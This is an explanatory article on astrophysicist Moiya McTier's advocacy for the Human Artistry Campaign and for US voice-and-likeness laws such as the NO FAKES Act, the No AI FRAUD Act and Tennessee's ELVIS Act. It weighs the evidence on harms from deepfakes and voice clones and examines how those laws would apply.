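# Moiya McTier's advocacy for the NO FAKES Act and other voice and likeness laws

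## Who is Moiya McTier, and what does the Human Artistry Campaign want?

Moiya McTier is an American astrophysicist, folklorist and writer. Since 2023, McTier has spoken for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' organisations that wants AI companies to get permission before using artists' work, voices or faces. In that role, McTier has backed laws against unauthorised AI copies of people. The most important are Tennessee's ELVIS Act, adopted in March 2024, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give each person a federal right over realistic computer-made copies of their voice and appearance. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

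McTier came to the subject from astronomy. They were the first student at Harvard to major in both astrophysics and folklore, according to *Ask me anything*, a Physics World interview (Durrani, 2023), and in 2021 they became the first Black woman to earn a doctorate from Columbia University's astronomy programme. Their research dealt with planets outside the solar system and how stars move around the galaxy, according to the Gairdner Foundation's *Moiya McTier*. Some of it used machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. CES's *Moiya McTier*, a profile published by the technology trade show, cites this experience as a reason McTier understands AI's potential and its effect on artists. The experience is a modest credential, because using such methods teaches an astronomer something about how they work but nothing about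 a singer's income or the law of identity.

McTier's first book, *The Milky Way* (2022), is the galaxy's life story told by the galaxy itself, with chapters alternating between science and mythology, according to Science News' *'The Milky Way' wants you to get to know your home*. McTier has also hosted podcasts on astronomy and fictional world-building, and co-hosted a mythology series for the US public broadcaster PBS. The Simons Foundation's *Moiya McTier* lists a second book, *Mothers of Invention*, on the history of creativity, planned for release in August 2026. So McTier makes a living from the kind of work the Campaign wants to protect, though more as an author and presenter than as a recording artist.

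The Campaign hired McTier in 2023 as "explainer-in-chief". Canadian Music Week's *Dr. Moiya McTier* describes the job as including helping to educate policymakers and fellow creatives about the promise and risks of AI. Later material calls McTier a senior advisor. McTier is the coalition's public voice, but neither title implies authority over the coalition, which works by consensus.

### The coalition and its principles

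The Campaign began on 16 March 2023 at SXSW, the music, film and technology festival in Austin, Texas, with just over 40 member groups. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* credits its formation to two trade bodies, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association. The founding list in RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) also includes many groups from outside music, such as the actors' and broadcasters' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, photographers' and illustrators' groups, and the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey.

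Membership grew quickly, reaching 150 organisations in 33 countries in the second half of 2023, according to TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, a column built around McTier's first major interview. By January 2026 there were over 180, according to GamesRadar+'s *Scarlett Johansson, Kristen Bell, and Vince Gilligan among 700 Hollywood creatives*. These counts somewhat overstate the coalition's breadth, because the member list on the Campaign's website in late 2024 includes IFPI, the record industry's global trade body, and five of its national branches as separate entries. Music bodies from Finland to Paraguay make up much of the rest. But the list also shows growth outside music, with members including the Directors Guild of America, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, the National Association of Voice Actors and two large teachers' unions.

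TheWrap reported that the major film studios and streaming companies had refused in 2023 to sign the Campaign's seven principles. Its columnist guessed that they objected to the fifth, which includes a demand that human creators get paid. The Writers Guild of America, then on strike against those studios, had not joined the Campaign either.

Most of the seven principles concern copyright. Principle 3, which bears most directly on voice and likeness, says developers may use performers' and athletes' voices and likenesses only with their consent, and must pay a fair market price for each specific use. Principle 6 adds record-keeping, so that performers could find out whether a developer had used their likeness to train an AI system. In principle 4, the campaign opposes any new legal exemption for AI developers. In principle 7, it asks governments to include creators when they make AI policy,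 and McTier's job is roughly to represent creators in that process. The campaign does not call for a ban in any of the principles, and in principle 1 it welcomes AI as another tool, like the piano roll and the drum machine before it.

The Campaign later reworded two principles that bear on voice and likeness. In the version on its website, the Human Artistry Campaign's *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, principle 4 lists the right of publicity alongside copyright among the rights from which AI must get no exemption. In the heading of principle 3, the Campaign replaced a call for compliance with "all relevant state and federal laws" with one for "free-market licensing from all rightsholders". A rightsholder can be a record label rather than the performer, and the labels' trade body helped found the coalition. The sentence on performers' own consent remains, so only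 the emphasis has shifted, but the Campaign's statements are best read with the knowledge that it includes both companies and the artists they sign.

### Why copyright does not cover a voice

Four terms recur in this debate. A *digital replica* is a highly realistic computer-generated copy of a real person's voice or appearance. A *deepfake* is video, an image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A *voice clone* is synthetic speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. The *right of publicity* is a person's legal right to control uses of their identity, mostly commercial ones. In the United States, it has so far been a matter of state law.

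None of the technical terms implies wrongdoing. The British singer FKA twigs told senators in 2024 that she had developed a deepfake of herself that speaks many languages in her own tone of voice, and that she objected only to other people doing this without her consent. The bills also define a digital replica more narrowly than everyday speech does, though how narrowly is disputed. In a 2025 letter included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the Digital Media Association (DIMA), which represents music streaming services, asked for wording that would cover only a realistic representation that a reasonable person would take for one particular individual and nobody else. That wording would probably exclude a vague resemblance or a blend of several singers.

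The 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve" shows why copyright is a poor fit for AI voice imitations. It featured an AI imitation of the rapper Drake, who had never recorded it. Drake's label, Universal Music Group, sent a copyright takedown at once, but the track had passed seven million streams on Twitter alone, as Sherwood recounts in *Beyond Name, Image, Likeness*. Copyright protects a particular song and a particular recording of it, but not the singer's voice. Someone who writes a new song and has software sing it in Drake's voice therefore copies no existing song or recording. Whether a developer may copy old recordings to train the software is a separate copyright question. A platform may still remove such a track after a copyright complaint, but the removal doesn't establish that the complaint was valid.

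The right of publicity fills part of the gap, but how much depends on the state. At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Chris Coons, the Delaware senator who helped to write the NO FAKES Act, complained that many state laws centre on celebrities who earn money from their likeness and leave ordinary people without a remedy (transcript in Iyer, 2024, *US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on "The NO FAKES ACT"*). A voice clone is available in every state as soon as somebody uploads it, yet the person whose voice it copies may have a good claim in one state and a weak one in another. In its original principle 3, the Campaign told AI developers to obey state and federal law, but there was no federal right of publicity at the time, so asking Congress for one was the natural next step.

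Streaming companies also wanted a federal law, but for a different reason. DIMA's president, Graham Davies, planned to tell the same hearing that new legislation should simplify and preempt (override) conflicting state rules, according to Axios' *Lawmakers to tackle artist AI replicas* (2024). But the Campaign wants to keep the stronger state laws. An unsigned passage in its April 2025 endorsement of the NO FAKES Act, published by The Trichordist as *@Human_Artistry Campaign Endorses NO FAKES Act to Protect Personhood from AI* (2025), praises the bill for preserving existing state rights, including Tennessee's.

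### The three Cs

TheWrap interviewed McTier while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, partly over AI. She said that the Campaign supported the strikers and their position on what they called the "three Cs": consent, compensation and credit. On this view, performers should be able to refuse, be paid if they agree, and have their names on the result. In its summary of a 2026 podcast with McTier, the speakers' bureau WWSG gives the same three principles as the framework for ethical AI.

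Two of them, consent and compensation, were less controversial than the strike made them look. On 18 July 2023 the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, said it agreed with SAG-AFTRA that a studio needs consent and must pay compensation if it uses a performer's likeness to generate a new performance. It applied this to background actors as well as leads. The Alliance did not mention credit in that statement, and the Campaign does not use the word in its principles either, although principle 6 asks for clear identification of where a work came from. A right over one's voice and likeness would secure consent directly and help with compensation, since a person who can refuse can also name a price, but it would do much less for credit.

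McTier acknowledged to TheWrap that they had no inside knowledge of the negotiations, but they were blunt about the studios. Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive, had called the strikers' demands unrealistic. McTier replied that Iger was the unreasonable one, because without writers, actors and crews "he wouldn't have a job". They also argued that a society suffers when people cannot make art freely. This reply is incomplete because it addresses the value of art, while Iger was talking about what the studios could afford.

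TheWrap's column also includes the call for a federal right of publicity, as a Campaign goal that follows from the three Cs. The columnist described this goal in his own words, then reported McTier's view that it was making progress with politicians of both parties. McTier described the right as one of several guardrails, another of which was to limit copyright to human works. The Campaign also wanted AI developers to train only on material whose owners had opted in.

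### What McTier has told lawmakers

TheWrap wrote that McTier had "recently testified" before this bipartisan group of politicians, which suggests a formal hearing. She is not listed as a witness at the obvious candidate, the Senate's hearing on AI and copyright of 12 July 2023. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists five witnesses: executives from Stability AI, Adobe and Universal Music Group, a law professor, and the concept artist Karla Ortiz. Nor does it include the Campaign among the organisations that sent in statements. Senators were already considering ideas like the Campaign's, though. Coons opened the session with a song in a cloned Frank Sinatra voice, which his staff had made with permission, and suggested that Congress consider a federal right of publicity.

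McTier also did not testify at the two later Senate hearings where the NO FAKES Act was the main subject or close to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024) lists six witnesses for the 30 April 2024 hearing, including FKA twigs, the head of Warner Music Group and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA. The five witnesses on 21 May 2025 included the country singer Martina McBride and Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA. The appendix to the printed record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), contains only one outside submission, from DIMA.

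The official records of these three hearings contain no transcript of McTier, and no public transcript of the 2023 testimony seems to exist. McTier may have spoken at a private briefing, which a columnist could easily call testimony. That would fit with WWSG's remark that McTier has spent considerable time on Capitol Hill with members of Congress. WWSG also calls McTier the Campaign's "lead spokesperson and lobbyist", but this is advertising copy from a firm that books McTier for events, and it is imprecise elsewhere. It says McTier was the first woman to earn a doctorate in astrophysics from Columbia, while other biographies say the first Black woman in the astronomy programme. The copy is decent evidence that McTier meets legislators but weak evidence that McTier has any formal status as a lobbyist.

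Members of the Campaign have testified to Congress on their own behalf, and their statements should not be attributed to McTier. The *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024) describes the April 2024 Senate hearing as "of existential importance" to the livelihood of SAG-AFTRA's members. In early February 2024, the head of the Recording Academy, the body behind the Grammy Awards, testified to a House committee in favour of the No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill with a similar aim to the NO FAKES Act. The Recording Academy reports that it worked closely with the Campaign in support of that bill.

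McTier's public record consists of interviews, podcasts, panel talks and signed statements. McTier appeared on *Inside NO FAKES Act*, a podcast that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA released before the April 2024 hearing. They also appeared on a panel about AI provenance at American University in Washington, which is listed in The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly*. The closest item to testimony is the Human Artistry Campaign's *Tell Congress*, a 2024 appeal that carries McTier's name and urges senators to pass the NO FAKES Act. It praises the bill for putting "every American in control of their own voices and faces". The Campaign's original claim was narrower, since its principle 3 covers only professional performers and athletes.

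## What harms does McTier say deepfakes and voice clones do?

McTier gave their fullest account of the harm in January 2024, in a signed statement supporting the No AI FRAUD Act that appears in BroadwayWorld's *Human Artistry Campaign Endorses Landmark No AI Fraud Act* (2024). McTier argues that a person's voice and face are part of that person's individuality, so nobody should use them without consent. McTier also says that copies can hurt performers' livelihoods and reputations, that fakes erode trust across society, and that the danger extends well beyond artists, which is why the statement asks lawmakers to "shield us all". The first claim is moral, and McTier gave no figures for the other three, which are factual.

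U.S. Congress' *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) would have given every individual a property right in their own likeness and voice. Anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised digital replica would have owed at least $5,000 per violation, and anyone who offered a tool built mainly to clone particular people would have owed at least $50,000. Both could have raised a free-speech defence. The bill never got out of committee and expired on 3 January 2025.

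### Consent and individuality

McTier wrote that the foundations of a person's individuality "should never be misappropriated or used without consent". McTier probably didn't mean "never" literally, since they were applauding a bill with a free-speech defence. A literal reading would rule out satire and a good deal of news reporting. The claim is attractive because it needs no proof of damage. On McTier's view, a singer can object to a clone that nobody listens to, just as a landowner can object to a trespasser who breaks nothing.

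Under the sponsors' bill, however, a person who used someone's voice without permission owed nothing if the harm was negligible. Harm included financial or physical injury, severe emotional distress and a likelihood of deceiving the public, and sexually explicit fakes counted automatically. Because lack of consent alone was not enough to win a case, McTier's factual claims about harm matter more than the moral claim might suggest.

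The bill also made the right "freely transferable" and let a record company with an exclusive contract sue over a copy of its artist's voice. This sits awkwardly with the idea that a voice is part of who somebody is. As a safeguard, a licence for a new performance in an advertisement or creative work required either a written contract and a lawyer for the performer, or a union agreement. But the Campaign's members had more than one reason for wanting the bill. In the same release, Richard James Burgess, who then ran the independent labels' association A2IM, spoke of artists spending years building a brand "with their labels" and of copyright's role in rewarding risk-takers. His defence of investment and McTier's defence of the person both support the bill, but they would conflict if a label and its singer disagreed about a clone.

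McTier made a different case in a podcast episode that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2024) released on 25 April 2024. In the passage SAG-AFTRA quotes on the episode's page, McTier says that laws giving individual artists ownership date only from the 1700s. They say that society now values art as a way of working through lived experience, which makes it "more about the process than the outcome", and that generative AI reverses this.

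This is a reason to prefer human art, but a weak reason for a right over one's voice. The deepfake that FKA twigs made of herself skips the human process as much as an unauthorised one would. An AI song in an invented voice also skips it, and copies nobody. The historical remark slightly weakens the case for such a right, because if individual ownership of art is a fairly recent convention, its defenders have to show that it does some good.

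The other podcast is "the brAIn", hosted by the media lawyer and columnist Peter Csathy. His published summary of McTier's episode, *AI Regulation Isn't Dead In D.C. (But It's Damn Close)*, says AI is "uniquely dangerous" because it can mimic an artist's voice, likeness and style, and so threatens their professional identity. It also warns that over-reliance on AI could bring "creative atrophy". The summary is in Csathy's words, so it is uncertain how firmly McTier treated style as equal to voice. The episode came out after 22 January 2026, because the summary describes the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign as recent, and MLex's *Human Artistry Campaign launches advocacy effort* (2026) gives that date for its launch.

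A voice identifies one person, whereas thousands of singers share a style, and most of them picked it up from somebody else. The No AI FRAUD Act would have covered a simulated voice only if people could readily identify the individual, either from the sound or from information shown with it. Singing in the manner of a famous performer would not have been enough. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) treats imitation of people and of artistic styles as one family of technology, but it classes Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house, as a "proxy figure" because many people's work went into its look. A consent rule works when there is one person to ask, but it is hard to say whose permission a Ghibli-like picture would need.

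### Performers' income and reputation

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found in January 2026 that somebody had put AI-generated covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile. She guessed that the uploader had run her YouTube performances through voice-cloning software, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). In March, a user of the distributor Vydia also claimed a share of the revenue from her genuine videos. Vydia later released the claims, and its founder, Roy LaManna, said they were separate from the covers and did not involve AI, so only the cloned covers bear on McTier's argument.

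Campbell sings traditional Appalachian songs such as "In the Pines", which dates back to at least the 1870s and which nobody owns. Copyright fits her case as poorly as it did the imitation Drake song, because the uploader took her voice. But the uploader also used her name, and a platform can deal with that by checking who is uploading. Spotify is testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles.

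The British folk singer Emily Portman had a similar experience. In July 2025 a fan congratulated her on a new album, *Orca*, though she had released nothing since 2022, according to AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025). The song titles were close to ones Portman might have written. This is decent evidence for McTier's point about reputation, which requires only that some listeners mistake the fake for the real thing. The country singer Martina McBride raised a worse possibility in *Statement of Martina McBride on S. 1367* (2025). Her song "Independence Day" is about domestic violence, and some fans have said it prompted them to leave an abuser. She asked senators to imagine a clone of her voice singing songs that excuse abuse. Such a song would hurt McBride even if she lost no sales.

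There is much less evidence that fakes reduce artists' income. Sony Music has said that it targeted more than 135,000 deepfakes of its artists' music for removal from streaming services. The figure is a rough measure of how much of this material exists, at least by Sony's own classification, but not of how many people listened to it or what any artist lost. The Campbell and Portman cases don't include a measured loss of earnings or work either. McTier carefully said that fakes have "the potential to harm" artists' livelihoods, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

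Some of the financial damage also does not involve copied voices. Michael Smith, another North Carolinian, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to stream them billions of times. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A right over one's voice would not have helped musicians against Smith, and prosecutors did not need one to convict him.

### Students and families

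McTier's broadest claim of the four is that everyone is at risk, and the Human Artistry Campaign has been more specific about this than McTier has. In their 2024 appeal to senators, which the Campaign published, McTier said that deepfakes create more victims every day. In an unsigned passage of its April 2025 release, the Campaign named three kinds of victim: students bullied with sexual deepfakes, families who lose money to voice-clone scams, and performers (Human Artistry Campaign, 2025).

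Deepfakes are a real problem in schools, but the size of the problem is uncertain. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, describes students using AI to turn innocent pictures of classmates into explicit ones. *Hand in Hand*, a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington civil-liberties group, draws on an online survey of 1,030 American students in grades 9 to 12, conducted between June and August 2025 with quotas and weighting to match the national population. According to K-12 Dive, 36% of the students reported an issue with deepfakes at their school.

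That figure covers deepfakes of any kind, so it could include a fake recording of a teacher as well as a fake nude. In the group's narrower survey on the 2023–24 school year, 15% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, as the group's Elizabeth Laird explained in Marketplace's *Illicit, sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show a rise from 15% to 36%. Both also measured awareness, and hundreds of students in a large school can hear about one notorious incident. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how many students were victims, though 15% of a national sample is too many to be explained by a few famous cases.

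The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025, and found 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The Campaign's example of a scam was a family that gets a call in a cloned voice. The FBI calls these "distress scams", and they accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of AI-related losses.

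The true figure is probably higher, because the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI. The count therefore leaves out victims who never realised the voice was synthetic, though it may also include some who blamed AI for a human impostor on a bad line. Even if the true losses were ten times as large, they would be a small part of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year.

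Copied faces and voices may do more financial damage through investment fraud. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that advertise with AI-made videos of celebrities and executives. Savers lose the money, not the people whose faces are copied, but a celebrity with the power to get the advertisement removed would protect savers too. The FBI's totals do not separate these cases from investment frauds that used AI in other ways, such as writing messages.

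### What existing law already reaches

The sponsors of the No AI FRAUD Act argued that state laws were inconsistent and sometimes too weak (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Salazar Introduces the No AI Fraud Act*, 2024). That is fair for the right of publicity but less convincing for scams, because taking money by deception is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. The difficulty is finding the caller. A right to sue is little use against someone you can't identify, and after a phone call there is no upload for a platform to take down. A bill aimed at fraud itself seems a better fit. One such proposal is the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which, according to the Office of Rep. Buchanan, would make it a specific offence to use a highly realistic digital impersonation of someone to defraud.

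The TAKE IT DOWN Act became federal law in May 2025, about a month after the Campaign cited harm to students as a reason to pass the NO FAKES Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Social media companies must remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request, and several states have their own criminal laws (Education Week, 2026). Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Education Week that schools should also use their policies to tell victims where to report an image, instead of only threatening the culprit. The property right in the NO FAKES Act would not give victims that information either.

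When McTier signed the January 2024 statement, sexual deepfakes were a stronger argument for a general right than they are now. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover every fake that could harm a student. Suppose a classmate clones a girl's voice and posts a recording of her making racist remarks. The clip is not sexual or part of a scam. She might sue for defamation, but that is slow and expensive. McBride called the NO FAKES Act a "perfect complement" to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it would also cover fakes that harass people or damage their careers. The strongest case for a new right therefore rests on performers like Campbell and on private people in the girl's position. The evidence about performers consists of individual stories. The 36% survey figure may include some cases like the girl's, but it doesn't count them separately.

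### Public trust

McTier also wrote that deepfakes degrade "societal trust". This could happen because people believe fakes and later feel cheated, or because they start to doubt genuine recordings. Both are plausible, but the evidence in this debate is mostly opinion. In the findings of the No AI FRAUD Act, the sponsors cited a Pew Research Center poll in which about 63% of Americans said that made-up or altered videos create confusion about current issues. The poll measured people's opinions about confusion rather than how confused they were, and it covered all kinds of doctored videos. Bukingolts lists an erosion of trust among the costs of AI impersonation but does not test for it.

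There is better evidence on reach. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to push divisive content about the US–Canada trade war at Canadians. The operators gave the influencers AI voices and redrew their lips to match. Between 7 August and the report's publication on 12 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million views, or roughly 6,900 views per video. The view count doesn't show whether the videos persuaded anyone, and neither it nor a poll can show whether fakes reduce trust in the news. To show an effect on trust, researchers would have to show fakes to one randomly chosen group but not another, then compare how much each group believes genuine recordings.

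Even if McTier is right about trust, a consent rule may not be the remedy. Under the No AI FRAUD Act a disclaimer was no defence, so a clearly labelled fake could still break the law, while a politician could authorise a misleading deepfake of themselves. Labelling seems a more natural remedy for the loss of trust. The network that Steel found raises both concerns, because its accounts used people's faces without permission to mislead viewers. But its operators are almost certainly outside North America, so an influencer with a new right to sue would struggle to use it against them, and would depend on TikTok and Instagram to take the videos down.

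## What did McTier say for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and what did it change?

While the No AI FRAUD Act remained in a congressional committee, Tennessee enacted a similar law in about ten weeks. Governor Bill Lee and the Republican majority leaders of both chambers introduced the ELVIS Act at Studio A in Nashville on 10 January 2024 (Cantrell, 2024, *Governor Bill Lee Introduces ELVIS Act For Likeness, Voice & Image Protection*). The House passed it 93–0 and the Senate 30–0. Lee signed it in a Nashville honky-tonk on 21 March, and it took effect on 1 July.

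The Campaign's members organised support for the bill at its committee hearings. On 13 February the singer and actor Chrissy Metz, the songwriter Jamie Moore and Jessie Richard of the RIAA spoke to a House subcommittee, according to *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum* (2024), a release from the Nashville songwriters' association NSAI. Two weeks later the Christian singer Natalie Grant and David Hodges, a co-founder of the rock band Evanescence, testified to the House Commerce Committee. Hodges then appeared before the Senate's commerce committee with Matt Maher, another Christian singer. Nearly 60 music advocates met legislators that day, the Recording Academy reported, and both committees approved the bill unanimously.

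The witnesses mostly described fears. Metz said that an unaccountable deepfake could tear down a reputation in a moment, and Maher worried about fakes that contradict a song's message. Grant, a mother of three daughters, talked about the exploitation of teenagers. RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024) does not credit McTier with speaking for the bill during its passage. McTier's contribution was two written statements for the Campaign.

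McTier made the first statement after the February committee votes, in a release that the Gospel Music Association (2024) published. McTier called the votes "a huge step forward" and praised the bill for "allowing responsible AI technology to thrive" without violating people's rights or threatening their safety and livelihoods. At the signing, McTier said the Act was "protecting us all from irresponsible and unethical AI" and that creative people deserve safeguards against AI "appropriating their art".

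### From advertising to any publication

Tennessee's earlier statute, from 1984, gave everyone a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, but not their voice. The right applied only when somebody used those things to advertise, sell goods or services, or raise funds. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, explains that legislators passed the statute largely so that Elvis Presley's estate could control his identity after his death.

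The ELVIS Act adds voice to the protections in Tennessee law. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), the enacted text, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. The Act also creates two new grounds for a lawsuit. People can sue anyone who publishes, performs or otherwise makes available their voice or likeness, knowing that they did not authorise it. They can also sue anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not agree. Neither ground requires an advertisement or a sale. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the text.

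*Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024) presents the Act as adding "voice" to an existing rule. Rothman welcomes that addition as overdue but thinks the other changes matter much more. Tennessee's common law, which judges develop case by case, probably protected voices already, though Rothman calls it an open question whether that law still stands. Fowler (2025), who defends the Act as a "gold standard", therefore probably overstates the case in writing that without such laws anyone could distribute imitations of a famous voice "without any legal repercussions". The likely common-law protection also means that McTier's description of Tennessee as a leader fits the new rules on publishing and tools better than it fits the protection of voices, where the state was fixing an omission.

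Living people and the heirs of the dead can sue under the Act. The heirs' right lasts ten years, then continues until they have gone two years without using the dead person's identity commercially. Keeping a singer's recordings on sale counts as use, so the right could last as long as they are sold.

A record company can also sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive licence to distribute the recordings. Rothman tentatively reads the Act as normally requiring the singer's permission for a clone, not the label's. If so, a label could not use the Act to stop a clone that its singer had approved. But Rothman finds the statute unclear, especially on recording contracts.

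Courts can order a defendant to stop, have the offending material destroyed, and award the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits. An unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,500 (Bailey and Pinkins, 2024, *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Seeks to Protect Artists' Voices, Names, Images and Likenesses*). The criminal clause predates the Act, but it refers to the list of unauthorised uses that the Act lengthened, so it seems to cover the new ones too.

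### A cloned track under the old law and the new

Suppose a Memphis singer finds a song on YouTube that she never recorded, sung in a clone of her voice. The uploader wrote the song himself and makes no money from it.

Under the 1984 statute, her claim would probably fail for two reasons: the statute did not mention voices, and the uploader was not advertising or selling anything. If he had put her photograph on the cover, that would have solved only the first problem. She could have tried a common-law claim, but its prospects were uncertain.

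Under the ELVIS Act, a person whose voice is imitated in an AI-generated song has to show that the voice is readily identifiable as theirs, that the uploader made it public, and that the uploader knew they had not agreed. Earning nothing from the song would not protect the uploader. Labelling it as AI-generated would not either, because this part of the Act does not require that anyone was deceived. The uploader could still argue that the song was a parody.

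She would then have a good chance of getting the track removed, but perhaps not of getting much money. The uploader has no profits to hand over, and she may struggle to prove that she lost work because of one song. Unlike the No AI FRAUD Act, the ELVIS Act sets no minimum award. Only members of the armed forces recover their lawyers' fees if they win, and they also get triple damages. Her record company could better afford a lawsuit and could bring the case instead.

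If the uploader is anonymous, McTier would need YouTube's help, but the Act has no procedure for requesting a removal. The Act may still give her some leverage. The law firm Phelps Dunbar thinks the publishing rule is probably aimed at social media companies, and once she has complained, YouTube could hardly deny knowing that she objects.

### Does it protect everyone?

McTier's "us all" is largely right about who holds the right. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes on the old statute, shows that an "individual" is any human being, living or dead, so nobody has to be famous to be covered. A schoolgirl whose classmate fakes a recording of her making racist remarks would have a claim that she lacked under the 1984 statute, which is a real advance for people outside the music business.

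But the girl has a worse version of the Memphis singer's problem. Although everyone has the right, it is most useful to people with valuable voices. She has no career income to lose and no record company to sue for her, so compensation for her actual losses may not cover a lawyer's fees.

The Act is also a state law. Richard told the subcommittee that "all Tennesseans" deserved protection, and Bailey and Pinkins describe the Act as limited to the state's residents. Its definition of "individual" contains no such limit, so nonresidents may be able to argue that it covers them, but McTier's phrase is safest read as a claim about Tennessee. McTier's remark about art goes further than the Act's text. The Act protects a singer's voice but not the songs, and it has no rule against training software on recordings.

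### Does it let responsible AI thrive?

McTier's claim is plausible for developers who ask permission first. Cloning with permission stays legal, so FKA twigs could still make her multilingual double. The tool rule is also narrower than it may appear, because a general music generator or video editor is not mainly for copying one particular person, even if somebody uses it that way.

How the law applies to companies in between is less certain. The maker of an app that offers 200 cloned singers could argue that the app's purpose is to make music in many voices, while a singer could reply that each voice model's only purpose is to sound like one person. Proskauer's *The King Is Back in the Digital Era* notes that some litigants may judge a tool's primary purpose by how its developers advertise it, and others may count only tools that exclusively and intentionally break the law. These tests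 would give opposite answers for many products. The knowledge requirement protects developers who make an honest mistake, but it doesn't determine a tool's primary purpose.

### Free speech and tribute acts

Rothman mainly objects that the Act is too broad. Its publishing rule covers more than performances, so as written it applies to news reports, documentaries and books, as well as ordinary people sharing clips. The old statute exempted news, public affairs and sports coverage outright. The Act adds exemptions for satire, scholarship and most screen portrayals of real people, among others, but every exemption now applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". Rothman expects their scope to stay unclear for a long time.

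In the bill's defense, Metz said that it "preserves all First Amendment rights", and Richard argued that opponents who wanted categorical exemptions were asking for freedom to use people's voices in ways the Constitution does not protect. Both points are fair, but they don't address why a documentary-maker would want a categorical exemption, and on this Rothman has the better argument. A state cannot punish constitutionally protected speech anyway, so an exemption that covers only that speech adds little. A categorical exemption would let the film-maker get a weak claim dismissed without first arguing a constitutional case.

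The warnings about ordinary people have held up less well so far. *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024), which quotes Rothman, predicted that some of the lawsuits would target regular people for doing things that used to be legal. The prominent suits have instead targeted large or well-funded companies. But lawsuits don't show all of the law's effects, because a threatening letter that makes someone delete a video leaves no court record.

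A more concrete worry is that the act could cover human imitators, since a "simulation" of a voice need not come from a computer. *Suspicious Minds*, an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, warned that liability might extend to cover bands. Most cover bands have little to fear because they sing famous songs in their own voices, but a tribute singer who sounds just like the original and puts recordings online has more reason to worry.

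### The Act in court

In the first major case under the Act, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over a college football commercial, alleging that the company's advertising agency had hired a Cash impersonator to sound as much like him as possible. American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit* notes that the estate did not accuse Coca-Cola of using AI. The estate needed the Act's definition of voice for its claim, but not the new rules on publishing and tools, because the 1984 law already focused on unauthorised advertising.

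Coca-Cola replied in May 2026 that the voice was not Cash's. It also invoked the First Amendment and argued that federal law overrode the state claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. No judge ruled on these arguments. *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed in early December 2026 to end the case permanently. They did not disclose whether the estate received any money.

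Two lawsuits against Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts, are closer to what McTier had in mind. Jason Isbell, a singer-songwriter who lives in Tennessee, and three other musicians filed a proposed class action in Boston on 31 August 2026. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the publicity laws of many states, including Tennessee's, and makes no copyright claim. The musicians say typing in an artist's name yields a song that evokes that artist. Suno says it filters such prompts.

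According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the prompt "jason isbell" produced an Americana track with what the musicians call his "clear male vocals and country twang". That description fits many singers, so if the musicians rely on the ELVIS Act, they will need better evidence that the voice is identifiable. Suno's use of their names may be a stronger point, but the Act's publishing rule covers only voice and likeness, so they would have to show that Suno used the names in advertising, sales or fundraising.

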